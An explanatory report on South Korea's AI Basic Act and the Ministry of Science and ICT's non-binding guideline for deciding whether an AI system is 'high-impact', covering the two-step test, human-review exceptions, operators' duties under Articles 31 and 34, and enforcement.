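# South Korea's Guideline for Determining High-Impact AI

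## From the AI Basic Act to the guideline, December 2024 to January 2026

The determination guideline (고영향 인공지능 판단 가이드라인) is a non-binding document in which South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT explains how a company can judge whether its AI system is "high-impact". The term comes from the AI Basic Act, the country's framework law on AI, which took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's newsletter *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), anyone who offers a product or service using high-impact AI must tell users so in advance and take measures to make the system safe and reliable. A company whose system is not high-impact has neither duty, though it may still have the separate duties for generative AI or very large models.

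### What the Act contains

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 with 260 votes in favour, one against and three abstentions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025). Lawmakers had merged 19 bills into it. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) attributes five to the ruling party, twelve to the opposition and two to both jointly. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, giving companies a year to prepare. South Korea became the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, with a general law on AI.

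It probably helped that most of the Act supports industry rather than restraining it. The amended Act's contents list, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026), shows a long chapter on training data, start-ups, small firms, AI clusters and data centres. The duties on companies come in the next chapter, after articles on ethics and certification. Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy bureau, put the share of industrial promotion at 80 to 90 percent, according to Bizhankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect*.

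A count of articles roughly supports that figure. Of the amended Act's 46 articles, six (Articles 31 to 36) cover what companies must do or should try to do, and two (Articles 40 and 43) cover investigations and administrative fines. Promotion makes up the remainder, a little over 80 percent, only if every other article counts as promotion, including those on definitions and ethics principles. The proportion also matters little to a company that sells a loan-screening system, since the same articles apply to it however many others the Act contains.

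Outside observers agree that the Act mixes industrial promotion with regulation, but differ on whether the mixture works. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, places the Act between a European model based on fundamental rights and an American one based on industry, leaning towards industry. 김 and 오마르 (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, call it the first law anywhere to combine national strategy, industrial promotion and regulation. They like the promotion but think the regulation could undermine it. They also expect the high-impact label to produce more paperwork than accountability. The amount of paperwork depends heavily on how many systems the label covers, which the determination guideline is meant to settle.

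### The general definition

Article 2 of the Act sets two conditions that a system must meet to count as high-impact AI. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the system must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be used in one of ten listed areas. These range from energy supply and medical devices to hiring, lending and the assessment of schoolchildren. A final clause lets the government add more areas by presidential decree.

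The definition excludes a system that does something trivial inside a power company, because it poses no serious risk to anyone's life or rights. It also excludes a system that could do serious harm in an area missing from the list, unless a decree adds that area.

The Act defines high-impact AI by what a system is used for, regardless of its size or technique. It deals with very large models separately, through duties that start at 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training computation. A general-purpose language model is therefore not high-impact merely because it is powerful, while a small statistical model that decides who gets a mortgage may well be. The same model can be high-impact in one customer's product and not in another's. This is sensible, since the harm comes from the use, but it means that nobody can classify a system by looking at the model alone, and that the classification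 can change when a company finds a new use for an old system.

### Operators, users and affected persons

The Act places its duties on "AI business operators" ("operators"), which can be companies, organisations, individuals or state bodies. An operator is either a developer, which develops AI and provides it to others, or a deployer (인공지능이용사업자), which offers a product or service using AI that a developer has supplied.

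Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives examples from the Korean market. Naver, with its HyperCLOVA model, and OpenAI, with ChatGPT, are developers. Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on top of AI models, may be a deployer. Someone who merely makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and publishes it is neither and has no duties as an operator.

One company can be both developer and deployer. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) gives the example of a firm that develops its own generative AI and uses it to offer loan screening, and so has to meet the rules for both generative and high-impact AI. A company can also become a developer without training a model. In its companion guidance on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (the "duties guideline"), the Ministry of Science and ICT takes the view that an operator that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact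 system has changed the model's purpose so much that it counts as the developer of the resulting system.

The Act distinguishes users from affected persons. A user is a person or body to whom an operator provides an AI product or service. An affected person is someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights the product or service seriously affects. Often the same person is both, but in hiring they are usually different. If a company buys a tool that ranks job applications and uses it to fill its own vacancies, the company is the user and the applicants, who may not know the tool exists, are the affected persons. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction in its hiring example, where job seekers are the affected group and corporate recruiters are the people using the system.

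The distinction matters because the Act requires advance notice to users. In the example, the toolmaker must tell the hiring company that the product runs on high-impact AI, but that notice need not reach the person whose job is at stake.

The line between a user and a deployer is less clear. Both may have bought a system from somebody else, but only a deployer goes on to offer an AI product or service of its own. A recruitment agency that runs a ranking tool for its clients is therefore probably a deployer, with duties, while a company that uses the same tool to fill its own vacancies is a user without them. The Ministry of Science and ICT's duties guideline does not clarify the boundary, because it treats a hypothetical buyer who "simply operates" a purchased system as a deployer.

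CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, objected to this while the decree was still a draft. It argued that "operator" was too broad and inconsistent a term, that the decree should separate the duties of developers and deployers more precisely, and that "user" should mean only the end user who receives the product, not companies that build AI into their own services. The ministry kept the statutory wording. It had little choice, since the Act sets the definitions and a decree can only fill in what the Act leaves open.

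### Which rules bind

The rules on high-impact AI come in four ranks, from the most to the least authoritative.

1. The Act binds. It contains the definition, the obligation on operators to review their own systems in advance (Article 33) and the core duties (Article 34).
2. The enforcement decree, a presidential decree, binds too. It supplies detail that the Act leaves open, such as the factors to weigh in deciding whether a system is high-impact and the procedure for asking the ministry.
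3. Ministerial notices (고시) go further into detail. The one on operators' duties has the force of a recommendation.
4. Guidelines contain explanations, examples and forms. They have no legal force.

The third rank, the notice on duties, is confusing because its recommendations are worded as obligations. It uses "must" for setting up a risk management plan with certain contents and for keeping the plan up to date. But Article 34(2), which the Ministry of Science and ICT reproduces in the duties guideline, only allows the minister to publish these details and recommend that operators follow them. Article 34(1) does require operators to have a plan, so an operator that ignores the notice still needs one and has to be able to defend it.

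A company can depart from an example in the determination guideline without breaking any rule, but it cannot depart from the definition in Article 2. If the company and the ministry interpret that definition differently, the courts make the final decision, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Following the guideline is good evidence that a company took care, but a judge may still disagree with the ministry's interpretation. Most companies will follow it anyway, because the ministry conducts the investigations and the guideline is the best available evidence of what it thinks.

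### Thirteen months of drafting

On 15 January 2025, six days before the Act's promulgation, the ministry announced that it would draft guidelines on standards and examples for high-impact AI under Article 33 (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and ICT announced guideline on standards and examples*, 2025). A text became public eight months later.

On 8 September the ministry presented the draft decree to the National AI Strategy Committee, the body under the president that coordinates AI policy. On 17 September it released drafts of two notices and five guidelines. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) reports that more than 70 consultations went into the package. The five guidelines covered the determination of high-impact AI, transparency, the safety of very large models, operators' duties and impact assessment. The draft determination guideline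 already had two steps, considering first the area of use and then the seriousness of the effect, and it gave examples for each sector of systems that qualify and systems that do not.

At that point, the government planned to put the decree through legislative and regulatory review in October and November, finish it before the end of the year and publish the completed guidelines. Law firms told clients not to wait for the final versions. In early October, Bae, Kim & Lee advised companies to review all their uses of AI and test each one against the draft criteria.

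The formal consultation on the decree opened on 12 November and ran for 40 days, to 22 December, as Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported. The ministry said it would put promotion before regulation and keep rules to the necessary minimum, and it promised to impose no fines for at least a year. It also said it had not yet settled the criteria for each sector with the responsible ministries. Comments on the guidelines stayed open until 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect.

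Startup Alliance, a network for Korean startups, surveyed 101 AI startups and found that 2 percent were preparing concrete plans for the Act, Korea JoongAng Daily reported in December. Nearly all the rest either did not know the law's details or had no specific strategy for complying.

Two percent of 101 is two companies. That is strikingly few, but the other 98 percent includes both founders who had never looked at the Act and founders who had read it and were waiting, which was reasonable while the decree and all the guidelines were still drafts. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 101 make anything that could be high-impact. The testimony of Jung Ju-yeon, a policy analyst at Startup Alliance, was more worrying. Jung pointed out that health care and education are popular fields for startups and could easily fall within the high-impact category, and expected companies to avoid legally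 risky areas from the planning stage. If that happens, the unclear definition will keep products from being built, and surveys of existing firms won't measure that loss.

On 31 December 2025 the National Assembly passed an amendment to the Act, which the government promulgated on 20 January 2026, two days before the original Act took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the amendment gave the National AI Strategy Committee its present name and a wider mandate, defined training data and created a legal basis for AI research institutes. The change relevant to high-impact AI was stronger protection in impact assessments for groups vulnerable to AI. DLA Piper lists no change to the definition of high-impact AI. The government filled in the details by revising the enforcement decree on 20 July 2026.

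The government promulgated the decree on 21 January 2026, three weeks after its year-end target, and it took effect with the Act the next day. The final guidance also came out on 22 January, through the National Information Society Agency, a public body that had hosted the drafts. It included the determination guideline and, as Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology released guidelines on obligations* (2026) notes, the duties guideline. Operators therefore got the final version of the test on the day they became liable to apply it, though the September draft had given them a fair idea of its contents and the ministry's promise of leniency removed much of the immediate risk.

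The ministry adopted a revised determination guideline a week later, on 29 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). It is unclear what changed. Comments on the draft had closed only on 21 January, and the ministry can hardly have worked the last of them into the version it released the next morning. The revision may reflect those late comments, but that is a guess. A company that downloaded the guideline in the Act's first week may have the earlier version.

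## How the guideline decides whether a system is high-impact

### The duty to review

Article 33 of the Act requires an operator to check whether its AI is high-impact before providing the AI or any product or service that uses it. In 정 (2026), *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, the lawyer Lee Keun-woo stresses that this check is a legal duty, although the guideline that explains how to do it is not binding. The ministry began taking confirmation requests online on the day the Act took effect. It tells operators to reach their own conclusion first and to apply only if they still need an answer.

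A company that never does the review probably faces no direct penalty, since Article 33 is not on DLA Piper's list of breaches that can lead to an investigation or a fine. If the system turns out not to be high-impact, the company will most likely face no consequences. If it turns out to be high-impact, the company has also failed to notify its users and take the required safety measures, and the ministry can act on both failures.

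A company also needs to record its review, especially when it concludes that its system is not high-impact. Lee reasons that a company without a record cannot prove that it did a review. The record should show which system the company compared with which area and why it thought the effect was not serious. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a practitioner's checklist updated in August 2026, suggests also recording the system's inputs and outputs, the groups affected, the severity, likelihood and reversibility of possible harm, and evidence such as test results and contracts. It warns against recording only the model's name, which is good advice because the Act classifies uses rather than models.

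Deployers face a further problem because the developer holds much of the evidence. Lee advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the developer's conclusion on whether the system is high-impact and the documents behind it. This helps only partly, because a developer that sells a general-purpose model may not know that a customer plans to use it to screen tenants or patients.

### Step one: the area of use

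Under the guideline an operator first checks whether its system is used in one of the ten areas in Article 2:

1. energy supply
2. the production of drinking water
3. the provision of health care, and the systems through which people obtain it
4. the development and use of medical devices, including digital ones
5. the management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities
6. the analysis of biometric information for criminal investigation or arrest
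7. judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening
8. the main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
9. decisions by public bodies that affect people, such as decisions on eligibility, benefits or charges
10. the assessment of children in nursery, primary and secondary education

No decree appears to have added to this list. DLA Piper's summary, which covers the January decree and its July revision, mentions no new area, and Lee still used the same ten areas at the end of August 2026.

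An AI system's area depends on what it is used for, not on the company's industry. Lee gives the example of a car parts maker that screens job applicants with AI. The company is not in any listed industry, but its screening tool falls under the seventh area. The parts maker itself may still be only a user, without duties. Similarly, a hospital's system for ordering stationery is not health care AI just because a hospital owns it.

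Some of the areas are narrower than their labels suggest. "Criminal investigation" covers only the analysis of biometric information, such as faces or fingerprints, so software that predicts burglaries from past crime reports seems to fall outside it. That software might still fall under the ninth area if the police use it to make decisions about the public. The education area extends only through secondary school, so it excludes university grading.

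The seventh area is broad because the Korean text gives hiring and loan screening only as examples, followed by "등" ("and so on"). Lee thinks that staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting could all qualify on the same basis. A company that considers only hiring and loans may therefore miss other systems that the area covers. Lee recommends a safer procedure, in which the company lists all its AI systems and compares each with all ten areas, one at a time.

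### Step two: how serious the effect is

A system in a listed area is high-impact only if it may also have a serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. This second condition is in Article 2 of the Act itself. Andrew Eichen's analysis of the final guidelines, written for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, is therefore mistaken in suggesting that the Act's wording makes all AI in the listed areas high-impact and that the ministry introduced the condition through guidance. The guideline adds a method for applying the condition, which matters a great deal because the Act provides none.

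According to Lee's account of the guideline in 정, an operator weighs these factors together:

- how far the risk reaches and how severe it is
- how often harm is likely to occur
- what happens if the system malfunctions
- how far a person really intervenes in the result

Eichen reports that the ministry provides separate criteria and examples for each sector instead of a single framework, and leaves operators to make their own assessment in context. This makes sense because a reactor has little in common with a school test. Operators have no formula or passing score to apply. A fault that wrongly cuts off a city's electricity once in ten years could count as serious because of its severity and reach, and so could one that wrongly rejects a few loan applicants every day, because of its frequency. Two careful companies with similar products can therefore reach different answers.

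The September 2025 draft contained more precise definitions. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's summary, "risk" combined the probability of harm with the severity of its consequences, and "impact" mainly meant negative effects that reach the level of an actual risk. Whether either was serious depended on the nature of the right at stake and how far the AI raised the risk above the existing baseline. These details come from the draft, and Eichen's account of the final guidance does not mention the baseline.

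Keeping the draft's baseline would matter. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a model that makes exactly as many unfair refusals as they did. The same right is at stake and the same number of people are hurt, but the AI has not raised the risk above the baseline. On a literal reading of the draft, the bank could argue that its model is not high-impact. The counterargument is that the baseline is only one of two considerations, and that a modest increase in risk can be serious if the right is important enough. It is much less clear that the importance of the right is enough when the risk has not increased.

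According to Bae, Kim & Lee's October commentary, the draft said that operators should preferably use measurements and indicators, without relying on them entirely, and should also consider the system's purpose, context, positive effects and social acceptability. Positive effects are a strange thing to weigh at this stage. Finding many tumours early makes a system valuable, but it doesn't make a missed tumour less serious for the patient. Benefits are a poor reason to exempt a system from safety measures, though they are a good reason to allow it onto the market, which the Act does anyway.

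The draft criterion for seriousness refers to "user rights", according to Bae, Kim & Lee's September summary. Taken literally, this would leave out job applicants, who are usually affected persons but not users. The same summary elsewhere refers to effects on natural persons generally, so the phrase may just be loose drafting. But in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University, finds a similar pattern across the ministry's rules. Park argues that the ministry used rulemaking to turn a law meant to protect affected persons into one that protects users, including companies that buy AI and build on it. In Park's view, this narrowed the law's scope and left developers protecting sophisticated customers who often control how the system operates. It is sensible for the determination test to follow Article 2, which refers to human life,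 safety and rights, not just the rights of users.

### Health care and medical devices

Eichen reports that a medical device's high-impact status depends on its class under the Digital Medical Products Act, South Korea's law on digital health products. For the second step, a manufacturer can therefore look up much of the answer instead of estimating the probability of harm from scratch.

Eichen notes that human oversight is not a factor in some sectors, and a test based on device class leaves little room for it. A hospital might not expect this, but a radiologist who carefully checks every scan makes the software safer without changing its class. The protected interests are the patient's life and physical safety, and presumably the ministry did not want a device's status to depend on the habits of each doctor who uses it.

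Health care AI that is not a medical device belongs to the third area, where the general factors apply. The boundary of this area is less settled than that for devices. Bae, Kim & Lee describe it as the establishment and operation of systems for delivering and using health care. The screening checklist is broader and includes AI that influences "care, health management or a healthcare-system decision". A program that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first fits both descriptions, and an error could kill someone. An app that suggests a daily step count fits only the broader one, and probably would not meet the seriousness condition anyway. A cautious company can use the checklist's broad question to decide which systems to examine, but a "yes" does not prove that a system is high-impact.

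### Energy

In energy, the main interest is again life and physical safety, since people depend on electricity and gas for heating, hospitals and much else. The screening checklist focuses on AI that influences major decisions or operations in supply, so a system that controls the flow of power through a grid is a strong candidate for high-impact status. Its failures may be rare, but one could affect millions of people. A chatbot that explains electricity bills and a tool that drafts the grid operator's annual report are weak candidates.

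Forecasting is harder to classify. Engineers who use a demand forecast as one input among several still make the decisions. But if the same forecast automatically starts and stops power stations, an error can directly disrupt the electricity supply. Adding an engineer who can override the system may not help much if the engineer has ten seconds to notice the error and no independent figures to compare it with.

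### Hiring and credit

Hiring and lending decisions affect people's rights, mainly their access to work and money and their fair treatment in getting them. These decisions seldom threaten anyone's life. For such decisions, Eichen lists three considerations besides human oversight: whether life or safety is at issue, whether the decision causes a major change in someone's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm.

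For example, a model that approves or refuses mortgages produces the kind of change the ministry has in mind. Software that checks whether an applicant has attached a payslip does not, provided that a missing payslip leads to a reminder and not to a refusal. A model that sets the interest rate falls between these cases, because it refuses nobody outright but can set a rate high enough to amount to a refusal.

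Recoverability is the hardest of the three to judge. A rejected applicant can usually apply to another employer or bank, which limits the harm if those employers and banks decide independently. But if many of them buy the same scoring tool, an applicant whom the tool wrongly marks down will face the same error at each one. An operator that looks only at one customer's decisions will miss this, while a developer with hundreds of customers is well placed to see it.

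### Transport and the remaining areas

The standard example in transport is a Level 4 self-driving car, which drives itself under set conditions without needing a person to take over. It easily satisfies both steps because it controls the main operation of a vehicle, a malfunction can kill, and no driver is there to prevent a crash. However, the draft's baseline, taken literally, would make this classification doubtful if such cars crash less often than human drivers, because the AI would then have lowered the risk.

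In drinking water and nuclear facilities, as in energy, the danger is physical, and the decision again depends on whether the AI influences safety or is merely used at the facility. Biometric analysis for the police puts a person's liberty at risk, so a false match can be serious even if it is rare. Among public bodies, a system that decides who receives a benefit has more impact than one that directs callers to the right office. In schools, a pupil's official assessment matters more than an unrecorded practice quiz.

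A company cannot rely on how other jurisdictions classify its system. Eichen warns that some systems that are high-risk under EU or Colorado law may not qualify as high-impact in South Korea, and vice versa.

### One case through both steps

Lee compares two tools that a recruiter might use, one that corrects spelling in applications and one that scores and ranks applicants. Both satisfy the first step because they are used in hiring, so an operator that applied only that step would treat them alike.

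The second step distinguishes the spelling tool from the ranking tool. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and the employer has time to interview 20. If the spelling tool malfunctions, some applications contain an odd word, but a recruiter can see past it. If the ranking tool malfunctions, it may put a well-qualified applicant at number 900, where nobody will look. This error affects access to work and can recur with every vacancy, and the applicant is unlikely ever to discover it. For Lee, the spelling tool assists human judgement, while the ranking tool in effect determines who is eliminated. The ranking tool is therefore probably high-impact and the spelling tool is not.

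A small change can undo this result. If the employer asks its supplier to make the spelling tool count each applicant's mistakes and reject anyone with more than five, the tool is now being used to select applicants. The operator needs to do the review again, even if the language model has not changed.

### How much human involvement is enough

In the ranking case, staff were assumed to rely on the ranking. Suppliers will often reply that a person makes the final decision, and the main dispute about the test is how much weight to give that reply.

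Nothing in Article 2's definition limits it to fully automated decisions, though on one view only those count. Counting only those would give companies a clear test, since they can tell whether a person has to approve the result, and it would suit the ministry's wish to keep regulation to a minimum. But almost any company could then escape regulation by adding an approval button.

The opposite view is that any threat to fundamental rights is enough, regardless of who makes the final decision. The Act's wording gives this some support. In both the Korean text and Bae, Kim & Lee's English translation, the definition covers AI that is likely "to have a significant impact on, or pose risks to" life, safety or rights. It is unclear whether "significant" also applies to the risks. If it does not, a small risk would be enough, and nearly every hiring tool would be high-impact. The ministry's draft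 required risks as well as impacts to be serious. That reading is more plausible, because under the broader one the second step would exclude almost no systems, but a court could still disagree.

The guidance falls between the two. According to Eichen, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if the review is largely a formality or the decision relies in substance on the output. Lee applies this to staff who simply adopt the AI's ranking. Nominal human approval hardly makes the effect less serious. Lee adds in 정 that a process with only an approval button leaves a record that the review was a formality, so a step the company added for its defence may become evidence against it.

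Critics considered the category too narrow before the Act took effect. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the ministry published the draft decree, while industry voices said regulation would hurt the country's competitiveness in AI. The exception for human review gives the critics a decent argument, because human supervision is also one of the duties that apply to high-impact AI. A company that supervises its system well can argue that the system is not high-impact and that it owes none of the other duties, including notice and explanations. The exception can be defended because it rewards companies for giving people real control, which most applicants would probably want.

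The lawyer Kang Ji-won has raised the hardest case, which is scores that staff only consult. Suppose a recruiter reads every application in full but sees a score, such as 62 out of 100, at the top of the page. The recruiter has authority, does real work and may believe that the score made no difference. A company could test whether it did by having some staff assess applications before they see the score. Counting how often staff depart from the score gives weaker evidence, because they may agree with it out of deference or because it is right.

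Such a test needs staff who already use the system, but Article 33 requires the review before the operator provides the system. A developer can design a screen that shows the application before the score and require in the contract that customers read both, but it cannot know in advance whether a tired recruiter with 300 applications left will do so.

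## What operators of high-impact AI must do from 22 January 2026

Article 31 of the Act requires operators to notify users. Article 34 requires them to take safety measures, which are to manage the system's risks, explain its results, protect users, keep people in control and document all of this. An operator that concludes its system is high-impact must start complying at once, without waiting for the ministry to agree.

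### Advance notice

The notice under Article 31 must state that the product or service runs on high-impact AI, but it does not have to describe how the system reaches its results or how often it is wrong. The same paragraph of Article 31 also covers generative AI.

After the 2025 consultation, the ministry changed its transparency guideline more than any of the others, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. Among other changes, it specified that the duty falls on "AI deployers", not on "users" such as an employer that only uses a screening tool it bought. But Article 31 itself applies to all operators, so it is safer for a developer that sells directly to users to assume it must notify them.

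### Managing risk

Article 34 lists five kinds of measures, and the National AI Strategy Committee may add others by resolution. In its duties guideline, the Ministry of Science and ICT turns the five into 65 self-check questions and marks whether each applies to developers, deployers or both.

Risk management accounts for 23 of them. The operator makes a plan, identifies what could go wrong, and estimates how severe and how frequent each harm would be. It then removes, reduces or monitors each risk, shares it (through insurance, for example), or accepts it if it is minor. Afterwards it checks whether this worked and revises the plan. Developers look for problems that arise in design, training and testing, such as poisoned training data. Deployers look for breakdowns and misuse in practice, and update their list from accidents and complaints. Both should also ask which groups benefit from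 the system and which bear the harm. This question is useful in hiring, where the employer benefits and the applicant bears the harm.

Operators must make someone responsible for this work. The ministry lets a small company assign an existing employee, but wants that person to be as independent as possible from the team that builds the system. In a startup with six engineers, that person will have little independence. Operators above an unspecified size should have an independent internal unit or an outside body evaluate their work.

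A company that builds on an open-source model cannot inspect or retrain everything, so the ministry suggests that it focus on checking published vulnerabilities, testing the model mainly through its inputs and outputs, and planning how to switch to another model quickly. The company should also run its own tests under the conditions of its service, because published benchmark scores may not hold there.

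### Explaining results

Article 34 requires an operator to be able to explain, as far as is technically possible, the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data.

The ministry makes the developer responsible for documenting how the model works and where it fails, and for recording the source, size, format and preparation of the training data. The training data record is mainly internal, and the developer decides how much of it to share. The deployer uses the material it receives to prepare explanations for users. The ministry suggests explaining the individual decision when a result substantially affects someone's rights, and treats a general account of the system as enough for minor outputs.

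In one sample answer, a supplier explains that its software flagged a chest X-ray because an irregular shadow resembles patterns in confirmed cancer cases, and warns that accuracy may fall for rare diseases. A doctor can use this explanation to decide where to look and when to be sceptical. The ministry's example deadline of 60 days after a written request is less helpful to a job applicant, because the employer will often have filled the vacancy by then.

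### Protecting users

Protecting users during development means collecting data lawfully, designing the system to withstand attacks and testing it repeatedly. Once the system is in use, it means monitoring it, taking complaints and giving users a way to enforce their rights, including compensation for harm. The ministry's notice lists compensation among the things a protection plan must contain, but the notice is only a recommendation. The ministry's guideline is weaker still, calling only for an effort to include a compensation scheme.

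The ministry says that the system usually affects its user directly, and that the operator should involve such users in testing. At a nuclear plant, however, the user is the plant's operator and the people in danger live nearby. The ministry concedes that protecting them goes beyond the legal meaning of "user", but still wants the protection plan to take account of affected persons. This is a sensible reading of the Act's purpose, but a company could decline the request because the ministry itself places it outside the Act's text.

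### Human oversight

The operator must decide in advance when and how a person should step in, for instance with an emergency stop. It must also schedule regular checks and train the people who run the system. Nobody has to watch the system around the clock. As an example, the ministry cites the body that processes about 54 million paper prescriptions a month for Britain's National Health Service. Software extracts the text, and staff check only the documents for which its confidence falls below a threshold.

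That works well for smudged handwriting but less well for hiring or credit, where the system may make its worst errors with high confidence. A model that has learned to mark down older applicants will not flag their scores as uncertain.

### Records and publication

Article 27 of the enforcement decree requires operators to keep evidence of their measures for five years, on paper or electronically. The ministry provides an optional form, the "safety and trust document" (안전신뢰문서), and a company can refer to existing documents instead of rewriting them. A developer and a deployer can prepare the paperwork together.

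The decree requires each operator to publish four items, at its premises or on its website:

- the main points of its risk management, including its policy and organisation
- the main points of its plan for explaining results
- its user protection measures
- the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system

An operator can leave out trade secrets as South Korea's unfair competition law defines them. The ministry advises companies to publish their management arrangements and users' rights, not technical specifications. It also expects them to show the full document, except for trade secrets, to users or the minister on request.

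Publication is the part of Article 34 most likely to help a rejected job applicant, because people don't have to be customers to read information on a website. But the applicant needs to know which product the employer used, and the decree allows the operator to post the information at its office instead of online.

### Developers and deployers

Article 27 of the decree treats a deployer as having taken the measures on risk, explanation and user protection if the system's developer has taken them and the deployer has not significantly changed how the system functions. If the developer did only part of this work, the deployer gets credit only for that part.

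This relief does not cover human oversight or record-keeping. A hospital group that offers a diagnostic service using software it bought can rely on the supplier's risk analysis, but it still needs its own records and its own people with the authority to intervene.

A change is significant if the AI is no longer the same in substance. The ministry considers performance, safety, reliability, purpose and context of use together. For example, a new logo is not a significant change, but using a customer service model to refuse insurance claims almost certainly is.

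The rule most affects companies that build general-purpose models into high-impact products, since the ministry treats them as developers of those products. For example, a startup that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model has to outline training data it has never seen. The ministry's advice on open-source models lets a company that doesn't know the details record the type of source instead, such as public or licensed data. This satisfies the requirement, but it won't help anyone find out whether the data was biased.

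A deployer can ask the developer for the material it needs, but the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate, so securing the material by contract is much safer. CCIA had asked for the decree itself to divide the duties more precisely, but the decree does so only in these few provisions. Most of the division is in the ministry's non-binding guideline.

### Other laws and foreign companies

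Under Article 34(3), an operator that has already taken equivalent measures under another law does not have to take them again. Annex 1 of the decree sets out when this applies. The ministry's duties guideline also has tables comparing Article 34 with laws on privacy, credit information and network security, but they mostly explain why those laws are narrower. A company that fully protects personal data may still have no plan for handling a model that wrongly rejects people.

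Large foreign operators without an address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, any one of these is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year

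A foreign company can also be required to appoint a representative if it is fined for ignoring a suspension or corrective order. The representative can ask the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company carry out its Article 34 duties. A small foreign company that sells a hiring tool to a few Korean employers will probably not need a representative, but Article 34 still applies to its product.

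### Impact assessment

Article 35 is weaker than Article 34. It requires an operator only to "endeavour" to assess a high-impact product's effect on fundamental rights before providing it, according to the text reproduced in the Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on impact assessment. State bodies must give priority to assessed products when choosing which to use.

For a company that sells to government, this preference may matter more than the duty. A company that sells only to private banks has much less reason to do the assessment. It could reuse much of its risk analysis, since the ministry encourages operators to combine the two, but the assessment focuses on rights, which a risk plan about outages and accuracy can easily leave out.

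### The completed hiring example

At the end of the duties guideline, the Ministry of Science and ICT fills in the form for a fictional company. Its product, AI-Career, reviews CVs and cover letters, conducts video interviews and decides automatically who gets the job. One model analyses applicants' faces, gaze and posture, another transcribes their speech, and a third scores their answers.

The main risk in the document is discrimination against a group. The company scores each risk from 1 to 5 for severity and for likelihood, then adds the two scores. A total of 9 or 10 is critical, while 5 or 6 is low. Large-scale structural discrimination scores 5 for severity. If neither the company nor the industry has a known case, it scores 1 for likelihood, and the total of 6 is rated low. This rating is too low, because discrimination by an algorithm is hard to detect and a lack of known cases is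 weak evidence that there are none. A company that copies the form should treat any risk that scores 5 for severity as serious, whatever its total.

The training data consists of 20,000 interview recordings, about 7,000 hours, and 65 percent of it comes from men. Documenting this share is useful because readers can see the imbalance and ask about it. The company also promises monthly checks for differences by sex, age and ethnicity, but its data summary gives no breakdown by age or ethnicity.

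To explain a result, staff retrieve the applicant's data, the sentences and video passages that influenced the result, and records of any problems with lighting or sound. They recheck the result if necessary and reply by email. Applicants as well as customers can object and have a human expert review the decision. This gives affected persons more than the Act's wording requires. The document contains no compensation scheme.

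Human oversight is the weakest part. If the system's confidence in a hiring result is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.80, the system displays a warning and the score, but nobody has to review the case. The "automatic halt" for persistent bias is, as described, an alert prompting the customer to look again. The ministry describes a better approach elsewhere in the guideline, in which a system pauses before refusing a loan and sends the case to a person for approval.

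The example also contradicts itself. The product makes the final hiring decision automatically, but its user guide forbids customers to reject anyone based on the AI's result alone. The company still answers yes to all 65 self-check questions, which suggests that a completed checklist is limited evidence of compliance.

### Fines and corrective orders

Chambers' *A New Era for AI* lists the breaches that can lead to an administrative fine of up to 30 million won under Article 43:

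- failing to give users advance notice of high-impact or generative AI
- failing to appoint a required domestic representative
- disobeying a corrective or cease-and-desist order

The ministry can fine a company over a breach of Article 34 only if the company disobeys an order to correct the breach or stop it. Before issuing that order, the ministry has to investigate under Article 40 and confirm the breach.

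A company that forgets a one-line notice can be fined immediately, while a company with no risk plan, explanations or human oversight can avoid a fine by complying once it is ordered to. The reason for the difference is that it is easy to check whether a notice exists, but deciding whether a risk plan is adequate takes judgement, and it would be harsh to fine a company for misjudging a standard that the ministry has only recommended. However, companies then have little financial reason to put these measures in place before an investigation starts.

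The order may be a more serious threat than the fine, since a company that has to withdraw its main product could lose far more than the maximum fine of 30 million won. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* puts that maximum at about $21,000 and notes that penalties are lower than under the EU's AI Act. For a foreign company that just reaches the 10 billion won threshold for AI revenue, the maximum fine is 0.3 percent of that revenue.

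### The grace period

The International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is deferring investigations and fines from January 2026 until at least January 2027, except in exceptional cases. Because corrective orders follow investigations, the deferral also suspends most enforcement of Article 34.

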